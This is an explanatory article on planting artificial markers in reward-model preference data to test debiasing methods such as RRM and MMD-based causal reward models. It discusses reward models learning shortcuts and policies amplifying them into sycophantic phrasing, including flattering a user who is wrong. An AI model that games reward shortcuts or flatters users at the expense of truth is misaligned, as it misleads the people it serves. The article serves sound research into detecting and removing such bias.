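# Planting synthetic spurious features to test reward model debiasing

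## What a planted feature is and how strongly it pulls on a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is with a single number. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model replaces human judges in this step because they could not read every response generated during training.

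A reward model can predict people's choices correctly for the wrong reason. If people prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long, a reward model that adds score for length will get many comparisons right, but it will also reward padding. A property that predicts the label in the training data without making the response better is called a spurious feature, or shortcut. One way to test the many methods for removing shortcuts from reward models is to create a shortcut on purpose. Researchers add a fixed phrase to some of the training responses, correlate it with the preferred ones at a chosen strength, and check whether a reward model trained with the method still gives the phrase extra score. The inserted property is called a planted feature, or marker.

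### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response was chosen and which was rejected. The label doesn't record how good either response is or how much better the chosen one was. To learn a scale of scores from thousands of these labels, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices.

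The standard rule is older than language models. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. In the textbook version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns strengths into scores that can take any value, and the rule becomes

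P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so a score difference of 0 gives A a 50% probability of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The score difference equals the log-odds that A wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's.

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and a bias can only show up as extra score that one response has over another.

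That extra score can include both the margin, which is the difference in score between two responses due to quality alone, and a bonus that the reward model adds for a feature unrelated to quality. The loss does not separate the two, so any bonus that improves predictions on the training pairs lowers the loss.

### Why experimenters plant a feature

Natural biases are shortcuts that a reward model learns from ordinary data or inherits from its base model. The familiar ones favor length, formatting such as lists and bold type, and flattery of the user. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that length and style biases were present in the earliest reward models and have persisted in later generations.

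Testing for a known bias is fairly easy. To test for length bias, for example, a researcher changes a response's length and as little else as possible, then compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Nobody can do this for a feature they haven't thought of. Searching the training data for suspicious correlations helps only partly, because it doesn't show which of them the model has picked up. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, separates the attributes that correlate with a label in the data from the possibly smaller set that the trained model relies on, and allows for attributes that no one has recorded.

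Even for a named bias such as length, we don't know how much the feature should affect the score. Annotators tend to choose the more informative response, and Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that more detailed responses usually have more words. Long responses therefore deserve some of the score they get. If a debiasing method halves the correlation between length and score, we can't tell from the data alone whether that is too little or too much.

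Researchers plant artificial features because they have no access to the true underlying features of real data, as Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) explain in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) uses planted features to test tools that explain a model's predictions. It trains models on contaminated data, so that a correct explanation has to point to the planted signal and nothing else, and each tool can be checked against that known answer. When a marker is planted in a reward model's training data, the experimenter knows what it is, which responses carry it, how strongly it correlates with the label, and that it should add nothing to the reward.

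*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what it means for a feature to have zero effect on a reward model. The model is counterfactually invariant to the feature if changing the feature, and only what depends on it, leaves the score unchanged. This is hard to check for length, because a hundred-word answer has no obvious fifty-word counterpart. For a planted phrase, the counterpart is the same text with the phrase deleted.

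### The choices in every experiment

Experimenters first choose a marker, which can be a fixed sentence at the start of a response, a formatting habit or a change of style. The marker should not affect the quality of the response. Experimenters often insert the phrase after people have labelled the pairs and keep the old labels, on the assumption that quality is unchanged. Those labels may no longer be accurate, since a line of agreement before an answer that contradicts the user arguably makes the answer worse. Networks also learn some markers more easily than others. In the image experiments of Yang and colleagues, networks generally learned noise patterns spread over a whole picture more readily than small patches in one place.

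Two numbers determine how the marker is distributed in the data. The injection rate γ is the share of pairs that contain the marker. The alignment α (unrelated to AI alignment) is the share of marked pairs where the marker is in the chosen response. The notation comes from Li and colleagues, who give γ = 40% and α = 70% as an example. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the marker would then appear in the chosen response in about 2,800 pairs and in the rejected response in about 1,200, and the other 6,000 pairs would be unchanged.

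Debiasing methods differ in whether they use information about the spurious feature. An informed method receives the feature, or a label for it, during training. In Li and colleagues' informed method, each training pair has a label for the biased attribute, and an extra term in the loss penalises any trace of that label in the model's internal representation. A blind method receives no information about the feature and has to find it or suppress it by some general principle. This difference matters a great deal when reading results, because identifying the feature is the hardest part of the problem with natural biases, and an informed method doesn't have to do it. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue that under their assumptions the non-spurious factors behind a text can be recovered whether or not a stand-in for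 the spurious ones is available.

Last, the experimenter chooses whether to measure the marker's effect on reward scores or on the output of a language model (the policy). To test reward scores, the experimenter can add the marker only to rejected responses and count how often the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. Another option is to compare two responses of equal quality that differ only in the marker, so that the whole score difference is the marker's bonus. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a held-out set of such ties and averages the squared differences. To test a policy, the experimenter either trains it against the reward model or uses best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and then counts how often the marker appears in the output.

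### How large the bonus should be

γ, α and the Bradley-Terry rule determine the size of the bonus that fits the data. The derivation and worked numbers are the author's own.

Take a pair of responses A and B, with the marker on A and not on B. Quality alone gives odds of e^m that A is the chosen response, where m is the margin of A over B. The position of the marker is a further piece of evidence. If A is the chosen response, the marker had a chance of α of landing on A. If B is the chosen response, then A is the rejected one, and the marker had a chance of 1 − α of landing there. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from quality by the ratio of these two chances:

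odds that A is chosen = e^m × α/(1 − α).

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds that A is chosen = m + log(α/(1 − α)).

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference between their scores. The reward model that best predicts the labels therefore scores each response by its quality and adds a fixed bonus of log(α/(1 − α)) when the marker is present. A model that scores one response at a time can represent this exactly, because the bonus doesn't depend on the other response. In unmarked pairs, neither response gets the bonus, so the score difference is just the difference in quality.

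The derivation's one assumption is that, once the label is fixed, the marker's placement depends on nothing else in the pair. Using a random number generator to place the marker guarantees this. Natural biases have no such guarantee, which is one reason the same formula would give misleading results for length.

| Alignment α | Ideal bonus | A better response loses to a marked rival if its chance on quality alone is below |
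|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no such pairs |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 1 | no finite value | 100% |

At α = 0.5, the marker is on the chosen response as often as on the rejected one, so it predicts nothing, however often it appears. Below 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty, which can be used to correct a bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a procedure that rewrites rejected responses to show biases discovered in existing reward models, then trains on the resulting pairs, in which α is 0.

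The last column of the table shows which pairs a bonus flips. When the marker is on the better response, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly but becomes overconfident. When the marker is on the worse response, a bonus of 1.39 (α = 0.8) flips every pair with a margin below 1.39, which means every pair where fewer than 80% of people prefer the better response. For example, if 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's margin is 1. Putting the marker on B changes the score difference to −0.39, and the reward model predicts that only 40% prefer A. If 88% prefer A, the margin is 2, and A still wins with a predicted 65%. Because the marker flips only close pairs, a reward model can have a sizeable planted bias and lose only a few points of accuracy on a benchmark full of clear cases.

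Training a policy can greatly amplify a planted bonus. In RLHF, the policy usually trains to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, with a coefficient τ that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward, a well-known result that *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) restates. A bonus of 1.39, which is log 4, therefore multiplies the odds of a marked response against its unmarked twin by 4^(1/τ). That is a factor of four at τ = 1 and about a million at τ = 0.1. If training reached the optimum, a factor of a million would take a phrase that once opened one response in ten thousand to about 99% of responses. Best-of-n is more limited because it can only select a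 marker that some of the n samples already contain.

Additive terms like this also appear outside planting experiments. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the idea of predicting ability in a Bradley-Terry model from features to Springall in 1973. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adds a coefficient for each presentation feature to a Bradley-Terry model of human votes in Compar:IA, a French arena for comparing language models. It reports ratings on chess's Elo scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, so a bonus of 1.39 is about 241 points. Its coefficients are associations, however, and may partly reflect unmeasured differences in quality. Planting a marker at random avoids this problem because its placement doesn't depend on quality.

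### Markers on both responses, and markers on only one side

So far each marked pair has had the marker on exactly one response. An experimenter can also decide separately for each response, inserting the marker into the chosen one with probability p and into the rejected one with probability q. Pairs in which both responses or neither carry it then say nothing about the label. In the remaining pairs, Bayes' rule gives a bonus of

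log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 this is 2.77, twice the earlier figure. Out of 100 pairs, 64 have the marker only on the chosen response and 4 only on the rejected one, a ratio of 16 to 1, and ln 16 is 2.77. In terms of the exclusive design, γ is 68% and α is 94%, so the marker now flips the preference on pairs where up to 94% of people would have agreed.

A design that adds a phrase to exactly one response in each pair is easy to confuse in print with one that decides independently for each response. *Beyond Reward Hacking* could be describing either. Its sycophancy experiment prefixes the chosen response with a phrase of agreement with 80% probability, and "conversely" the phrase appears in the rejected response with 20% probability. The ideal bonus is 1.39 if exactly one response in each pair has the phrase, and 2.77 if the two draws are independent. Anyone comparing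 the result with another experiment at "80%" should consider both possibilities.

If only chosen responses are marked and there are no counterexamples, α is 1 and the formula has no finite value, because a larger bonus always lowers the loss a little further. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same point about preference labels in general: a target probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. Actual reward models stay finite, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to regularisation and the underfitting it causes. So in an experiment with α = 1, the measured bonus reflects the learning rate, the number of steps and the regularisation at least as much as the data. If the phrase occurs naturally in a few rejected responses, the optimum is finite but still high. For example, the formula gives 6.9 if half of the chosen responses and one in a thousand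 rejected responses contain the phrase.

### What the injection rate changes

The formula for the bonus does not include the injection rate γ, because unmarked pairs provide no evidence about the marker. If α is 0.8, the formula gives a bonus of 1.39 whether the marker appears in 1% of pairs or 80%.

γ does change the speed of learning. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs with no separate reward model. In the simplified setting they study, its loss is also a logistic regression on feature differences, so the results transfer to a reward model of the same linear form. They show that the first training step pushes the weight on a spurious feature in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses.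 If a marker counts as +1 on the chosen response, −1 on the rejected response and 0 in unmarked pairs, that average is γ(2α − 1). At α = 0.7, it is 0.08 for γ = 20% and 0.32 for γ = 80%, so the push is four times as strong at the higher γ.

By the end of training, however, the bonus does not depend on γ in the approximate solution of Moya and colleagues, leaving aside a term for the correlation between the marker and quality. The solution divides the average difference by the average squared difference, which is γ for this marker, so γ cancels and the bonus is 2(2α − 1). This gives 0.8 at α = 0.7 and 1.2 at α = 0.8, close to the exact values of 0.85 and 1.39. The approximation assumes small score differences, so it breaks down at α = 1, where it gives 2. The same analysis proves that more data from the same distribution does not remove the reliance on the feature. The bonus correctly fits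 the training distribution, and a larger sample only estimates it more precisely.

γ also affects how precisely the bonus can be estimated. Take 1,000 pairs with α = 0.8 and responses that are evenly matched in quality. With γ = 40%, 400 pairs are marked, and the standard error on the estimated bonus is about 0.13. With γ = 1%, only ten are marked, and the standard error is about 0.79, more than half of the bonus. In roughly one such dataset in nine, all ten markers would land on the chosen response by luck, and no finite bonus would fit best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn of the same effect with ordinary preferences, where a true rate of 0.8 can look like 1 in a handful of samples. Larger datasets remove most of this problem. With 80,000 pairs, a rate of 1% still yields 800 marked pairs and a standard error of about 0.09.

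A low planting rate doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning the feature. In 2022, Yang and colleagues stamped a pattern on images from a single class and found that networks could learn the association from one to three stamped images in a training set of 50,000 or more. Those networks were image classifiers, though, and the pattern never appeared with any other class, whereas a marker with α = 0.7 has counterexamples in the training data that weaken the association.

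The best direct evidence on γ for reward models is the grid of settings that Li and colleagues ran. They held α at 70%, trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model at each value of γ, and tested it on pairs with the marker on the rejected response. Accuracy was 83.1% at γ = 20%, 82.6% at 40% and 79.7% at 80%. On the unmarked versions of the same pairs it was 85.2%, 84.4% and 86.4%, so a general loss of quality is unlikely to explain the decline. If all three models had reached the ideal bonus of 0.85, the marker should have flipped about the same pairs each time. The models trained at lower γ most likely stopped short of that bonus, though with a single figure for each setting, the half-point difference between 20% and 40% could easily be noise.

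## A stock opening phrase added to one chosen response in ten

In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an early planting experiment on a blind method. They trained Gemma-2-9b-it, an open-weight language model from Google, on about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public collections. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of each chosen response with probability 0.1 and left the rejected responses unchanged. In the notation used so far, γ is about 10% and α is 1.

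The ideal bonus is therefore infinite, unless some rejected responses already opened with the phrase. If one in a thousand did, the log-odds formula for independent placement gives a bonus of about 4.7, enough for a response with the phrase to beat an otherwise identical one without it 99% of the time.

### Why preference data alone can't expose an artifact

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A prompt and two responses determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one response serves that prompt than the other. The responses alone determine a context-free artifact A, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. S has an arrow to the preference label. A may also have one, but a good reward model should behave as if it didn't.

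Proposition 3.1 of the paper states that ordinary reward model training cannot always tell the two graphs apart. The proof uses an extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated, so that A = kS + d for some constants k and d, with k positive. Suppose that people in fact ignore the artifact, and the log-odds of their choice are bS + c. The same quantity can be written as

bS + c = (b − k)S + A + (c − d).

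On the right-hand side, the artifact has a coefficient of 1, as if people cared about it directly. Both sides predict the same probability for every pair, so no number of such pairs could distinguish them. The same would happen with length if the difference in length between two answers were always exactly proportional to the difference in quality.

A planted phrase is a harder case than the one in the proof, where the true and false explanations fit equally well. Liu and colleagues added the phrase after the labels existed, and only to chosen responses, so a false explanation in which people strongly prefer the phrase fits the training labels better than the true one. Any method that only tries to fit those labels well will learn to reward the phrase.

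A blind method therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the labels. RRM assumes that real quality depends on the prompt and that artifacts don't. For example, a good answer about boiling eggs becomes useless when paired with a question about Peru, but its bold type and opening phrase stay the same.

This assumption also determines which errors the method will make. Some properties make a response better under any prompt, and Liu and colleagues give safety as an example. Their procedure can label a safe and an unsafe response as equally good when neither answers the prompt, so they suggest screening the new pairs with a separate safety model. The opposite error involves shortcuts that depend on the prompt, such as repeating the question's wording at the start of the answer. RRM would probably leave this shortcut in place or strengthen it, because responses borrowed from other prompts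 never repeat the right question.

### Mixing responses from other prompts

RRM changes the training data but not the loss or the architecture. For each prompt, it picks two other prompts at random by shuffling the dataset twice. Suppose the first prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the other two ask for the capital of Peru and how to sort a list in Python. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, so there are six responses and 15 possible pairs to place under the egg question.

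One of the 15 pairs is the original, and it keeps its label. In eight others, which Liu and colleagues call non-contextual, one response is about eggs and the other is about Peru or Python. The egg response is labeled the winner in all eight, even when people originally rejected it, on the reasoning that a rejected response is still a passable attempt at its own prompt. The remaining six pairs contain no egg response and are labeled ties, meaning the model should give each side a 50% chance.

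The pairwise reward model used here takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs the probability that the first response is better, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would score each response separately. A bonus for the phrase is therefore a shift in the log-odds of that probability.

### On which side the phrase falls

The counts below and the bonuses computed from them are the author's own analysis. They assume that the planted phrase travels with its response into the new pairs, as it does if the experimenter plants first and mixes afterwards. For every 1,000 original pairs, the expected numbers are:

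| Type of pair | Pairs | Phrase on the winner only | Phrase on the loser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Prompt's own chosen response beats a chosen response from elsewhere | 2,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Own chosen response beats a rejected response from elsewhere | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Own rejected response beats a chosen response from elsewhere | 2,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Own rejected response beats a rejected response from elsewhere | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

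Across the 8,000 non-contextual pairs, the phrase appears only in the winning response in 380 pairs and only in the losing response in another 380. Each response is used as often as the one that fits the prompt as it is as the one that doesn't, so the same balance holds for any property of the responses and any planting rate. The method is blind because nobody has to name the property.

Adding the original pairs gives 480 against 380. The formula from the previous section doesn't apply directly to these counts, because it assumes that the balanced pairs are informative about the phrase, and most of them aren't. If it did, the bonus would be log(480/380), or 0.23, and the problem would be nearly solved.

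Training on pairs that put the phrase on an off-topic response barely reduces the model's bonus for the phrase, because the model can already rank these pairs correctly by topic. On each pair, the training loss moves the scores in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome. Suppose the model scores a response that fits the prompt 6 points above one that doesn't, and has learned a bonus of 2 points for the phrase. When the phrase is on the off-topic response, the fitting response still leads by 4 points and the model gives it a 98% chance of being preferred, so the update against the phrase is scaled by only 0.018.

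Ties are different because neither response fits. If the two responses are otherwise alike, their scores differ only by the phrase's bonus of 2. The model then predicts 88% where the label is 50%, so the push against the phrase is 0.38, about 21 times as strong. These pairs are also plentiful, as 580 of the 6,000 ties have the phrase in exactly one response.

The next table is for a model that adds the same bonus for the phrase under every prompt. It shows the bonus at which all these pushes cancel out. The two responses in each original pair are evenly matched in quality.

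| Training pairs | Lead of a fitting response over an off-topic one | Fitted bonus | Marked response beats its unmarked twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | any | no finite value | approaches 100% |
| Original and non-contextual | 4 | 1.3 | 78% |
| Original and non-contextual | 6 | 2.3 | 91% |
| Original and non-contextual | 8 | 3.3 | 97% |
| Original, non-contextual and ties | 6 | 0.3 | 57% |

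Without ties, the correction weakens as the reward model gets better at spotting off-topic responses. With ties, a small bonus for the phrase remains, because the original pairs are still in the training data and the phrase still predicts the winner in them. The paper's Proposition 3.2 makes the stronger claim that training on the combined data leaves no causal arrow from the artifact to the label. Its proof relies on the independence built into the new pairs and does not account for the correlation left in the old ones.

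### What the filter changes

Liu and colleagues trained on only some of the 14 new pairs per prompt. They first trained an ordinary reward model, used it to score a random half of the new pairs, and kept a pair only if the prediction was at least 0.2 away from the correct probability. The final training set had 2.4 million examples, so they kept about a third of the scored pairs.

Judging by the same additive picture, this filter not only saves computing time but also tilts the balanced set toward pairs that count against the phrase. Suppose that the ordinary model has learned a bonus of 3 for the phrase. If two responses are equally irrelevant and neither has the phrase, the model predicts 50% and the filter drops the pair. If one of them has the phrase, the prediction is 95% and the filter keeps the pair. Non-contextual pairs stay only if the model gives the fitting response at most an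 80% chance. Suppose that the fitting response leads by 4 points without the phrase. Adding the phrase to the off-topic response cuts the lead to 1 and the chance to 73%, so the pair stays. If the phrase is on the fitting response, or on neither, the chance is above 80% and the filter drops the pair. The filter has the same effect for any other feature the ordinary model has wrongly learned to reward, even if no one has identified it.

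The filter may explain why ties mattered less in practice than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues trained a version without ties on ordinary data, with nothing planted, and used it to train a language model. On AlpacaEval-2, where a judge compares answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate was 51.7% without ties and 52.5% with them. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the version without ties scored slightly higher, 8.44 against 8.31. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for the planted phrase, where the effect of ties would be easiest to see.

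Assuming a fixed bonus for the phrase is also a simplification. A large network reads the prompt, so it could satisfy every label by rewarding the phrase when both responses fit the prompt and ignoring it when neither does. It would then score all the tied pairs correctly but stay as biased as before on matched prompts, where the bias matters. The data doesn't rule this out, so only an experiment can show whether a model that learns to ignore the phrase on mismatched prompts also ignores it on matched ones.

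### The best-of-n test

The planted-phrase test checks this, since every response in it answers its own prompt. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the planted data. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses from Gemma-2-9b-it for each AlpacaEval-2 prompt and put the phrase in front of each response with probability 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Each reward model selected one response per prompt, and they measured the share of selected responses that had the phrase.

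Random placement makes this measure easy to interpret. A reward model that is indifferent to the phrase picks marked responses at the rate at which the experimenter added them. One that always prefers the phrase picks a marked response whenever the sample contains one. The following limits are simple arithmetic and do not come from the paper:

| Share of samples given the phrase | Winners with the phrase, indifferent model | Always prefers it, best of 8 | Always prefers it, best of 64 |
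|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

The most sensitive setting is best-of-64 with the phrase on 5% of samples, where the share of selected responses containing the phrase can fall anywhere from 5% to 96%. When 50% of samples have the phrase, the possible range is half as wide.

Liu and colleagues plot the shares as curves but give no values in the text. They conclude that selection with RRM was more robust to the phrase than selection with the ordinary model. This is decent evidence that some of the indifference carries over to matched prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the bonus is left. A model that picked responses with the phrase 40% of the time at the 5% setting would still be badly biased, even though it would be far more robust than one that picked them 96% of the time.

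In an appendix, the team repeated the test with two markers at once. They put a tenth of the chosen responses in bold, then added an emoji to the end of a tenth, and tested only the emoji. RRM was again the more robust of the two models. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on something peculiar to the phrase.

Both tests used a single planting rate and put the markers only on chosen responses (α = 1). With α at 1, the size of the ordinary model's bonus depends partly on the training schedule, which was one pass over the data in batches of 128, each with about 13 marked pairs. A longer run might have made the ordinary model look worse and the gap larger. Natural biases such as length have many counterexamples, but the experiment included no partial correlation, such as α = 0.7, to test whether RRM also helps in that case. It also included no third reward model trained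 on the unplanted data, which would have shown how much Gemma favors the phrase to begin with.

### How RRM has fared since

Most later evidence on RRM concerns natural biases. In the original paper, RRM raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. The overall gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in math and code, so RRM had less to improve.

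Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, retrained RRM as a baseline for their method, Crome. Crome has a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse on one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and trains on the resulting pairs. They trained a pairwise and a Bradley-Terry reward model from each of three base models. RRM beat ordinary training on average RewardBench accuracy in all six cases, by 1.3 to 12.5 points. Crome beat RRM in all six, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, although RRM scored higher on difficult chat questions in three of them.

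Srivastava and colleagues list RRM's augmentation as an example of strategies that can be coarse, but Crome borrows its ties. The main version of Crome places two answers under an unrelated question and trains the model to score them equally. Every version with some form of tie did better than the version without. This result fits the analysis above better than RRM's own comparison, where ties had almost no effect. The two results don't strictly conflict, though, because Crome's other pairs are very different from RRM's.

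Other groups have also found the mixing useful. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes comparing a response with random responses from other prompts as "an approach we find to be effective". Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used RRM as a baseline in *BIASREDUCER*. They adapted it to five finished reward models and measured mean gains of 4.2 to 4.8 points on three benchmarks of superficial bias. They mention extra pairs with a winner and a loser but no ties, so these gains may understate what the full method can do.

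The Crome and BiasReducer comparisons did not plant a feature in the training data. Li and colleagues planted a flattering phrase, but their main baselines were a standard Bradley-Terry model and InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's internal representation to remove irrelevant information. They explain that most other debiasing methods either target length or have no public code.

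## The phrase "Yes, you are right." and methods that are told about it

Liu and colleagues gave RRM no information about the phrase they had planted. Two later teams planted the sentence "Yes, you are right." and gave their methods a label for it. In the sycophancy experiment of *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues sorted responses by whether they contained the phrase, and Li and colleagues labeled each pair. Their experiments test whether a training penalty can stop a reward model from using a shortcut that the researchers have already identified.

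### Agreeing with a user who is right

Wang and colleagues built on a public set of factual questions in which the user also guesses the answer. They chose the version in which the user names the correct answer and adds that they are not sure. The dataset has 1,727 examples.

As the first section noted, putting the phrase on the chosen response with 80% probability and on the rejected one with 20% could mean either of two designs. The expected counts show how much they differ:

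| | Exactly one response gets the phrase | Separate draw for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase on the chosen response only | 1,382 | 1,105 |
| Phrase on the rejected response only | 345 | 69 |
| Phrase on both | 0 | 276 |
| Phrase on neither | 0 | 276 |
| Ideal bonus | log(1,382/345) = 1.39 | log(1,105/69) = 2.77 |
| Standard error of the bonus | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The standard errors are the author's own and assume evenly matched responses. They are small in both columns, so the dataset is large enough for a reward model to learn a strong bonus under either reading.

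The phrase is an odd stand-in for sycophancy here because the user is always right, so a response that opens with "Yes, you are right." and then gives the correct answer is accurate. The data also contains a second, unplanted shortcut. If the chosen response is always the correct one, it always agrees with the user's guess, so agreement in substance perfectly predicts which response is chosen. A reward model can learn to favor that agreement, which is much closer to what people usually mean by sycophancy. Giving a method labels for the phrase does nothing to prevent this.

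The same collection of questions allows a stricter test. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) lists 1,817 prompts from it in which the user guesses a wrong answer. The phrase would be a false reply to these prompts, so a policy that still produced it would be flattering the user at the expense of the truth.

### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

Wang and colleagues call their method the causal reward model. It adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

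loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × MMD(scores with the phrase, scores without it).

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To compute it, take a smooth function, average it over each group, and square the difference between the two averages. The MMD is the largest value that any function in a fixed class can reach. In practice it comes from a kernel k, which measures how similar two scores are:

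MMD = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 × average of k(a, b),

where a and a′ are scores from one group and b and b′ are scores from the other. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). If every response with the phrase scores 2 and every response without it scores 0, the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. It falls to 0.79 when the gap is 1 point and to 0 when the gap closes. It also rises when two groups have the same average but different spreads.

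The penalty compares groups of responses, so it doesn't require pairs of texts that differ only in the spurious feature. This is useful for length, where Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins and compare every pair of bins. But they point out that matching the groups is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring a feature. A reward model could add score for the phrase on history questions and subtract the same amount on science questions, and the distributions of scores with and without the phrase would still match.

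The choice of groups matters as well. The unconditional form of the penalty compares all responses that have the phrase with all responses that don't. But 80% of the responses with the phrase are chosen ones, against 20% of those without it, so the two groups differ in quality. Suppose that quality alone puts chosen responses Δ points above rejected ones on average, and that the phrase adds a bonus of b. The average scores of the two groups then differ by

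0.8Δ − 0.2Δ + b = 0.6Δ + b.

This is zero when b = −0.6Δ. If Δ is 2, the averages match only when the phrase lowers a response's score by 1.2 points. The reward model can also lower the penalty by shrinking Δ, which makes it worse at separating good answers from bad ones. Ng and colleagues' theory of informed debiasing has a similar limit. The part of a text that their method recovers is by definition independent of the label for the spurious feature, but quality is not independent of a phrase that appears mostly in the better responses.

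The conditional form compares chosen responses that have the phrase with chosen responses that don't, and does the same for rejected responses. Because the experimenter placed the phrase at random within each group, responses with and without it are equal in quality on average. Their average rewards therefore differ only by the bonus b, and match only when b is zero.

The conditional and unconditional penalties both come from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), where the choice between them depends on how the data arose. The conditional penalty suits anti-causal data, where the label comes first and shapes the text. Planting a phrase based on the label produces such data. In the paper's test on synthetic anti-causal data, changing the spurious feature flipped 1.4% of predictions under the conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best unconditional one. A strong unconditional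 penalty also reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues give a different reason for trying the conditional penalty, and their causal diagram has an arrow from the spurious factor to the human label. That arrow reasonably describes annotators who are swayed by length, but in their planting procedure the label determines the phrase.

### Fifty responses to each prompt

Wang and colleagues measured how the penalty affected a policy. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a mix of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and the planted data. They then trained the reward models and used each one to train the policy for two epochs with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and reported the share of prompts where all 50 contained the phrase, averaged over three PPO runs.

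The last two columns of this table are the author's own arithmetic:

| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses have the phrase | Share of responses with the phrase, if equal for all prompts | Possible range of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% | 99.8% | 93% to 99.9% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% | 99.1% | 63% to 99.3% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% | 96.8% | 20% to 98.4% |

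A prompt drops out of the count if even one of its responses lacks the phrase. The drop from 92.67% to 19.78% could therefore mean that the phrase nearly vanished from the responses to four prompts in five, or that it went from almost every response to about 97% of them. Confusingly, the paper also describes the check as whether the phrase appears in "any" of the responses, which would be a far looser count.

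The table also has no row for the policy before PPO. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on chosen responses, most of which contained the phrase, and they note that the fine-tuned model tends to produce the phrase by default. A reward model that neither favored nor penalized the phrase would leave its frequency roughly unchanged. To tell which of the three reward models came closest to this, we need to know how often the policy produced the phrase before PPO.

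The three published numbers fit two different accounts, depending on where the fine-tuned model started. If it copied the training data and used the phrase in 80% of its responses, all 50 responses would contain the phrase for about one prompt in 70,000, since 0.8^50 is about 0.000014. All three reward models would then have increased the phrase's use, with the conditional penalty increasing it least. If all 50 responses instead contained the phrase for nearly 90% of prompts at the start, the standard reward model changed almost nothing, and the conditional penalty produced a reward model that discouraged the phrase.

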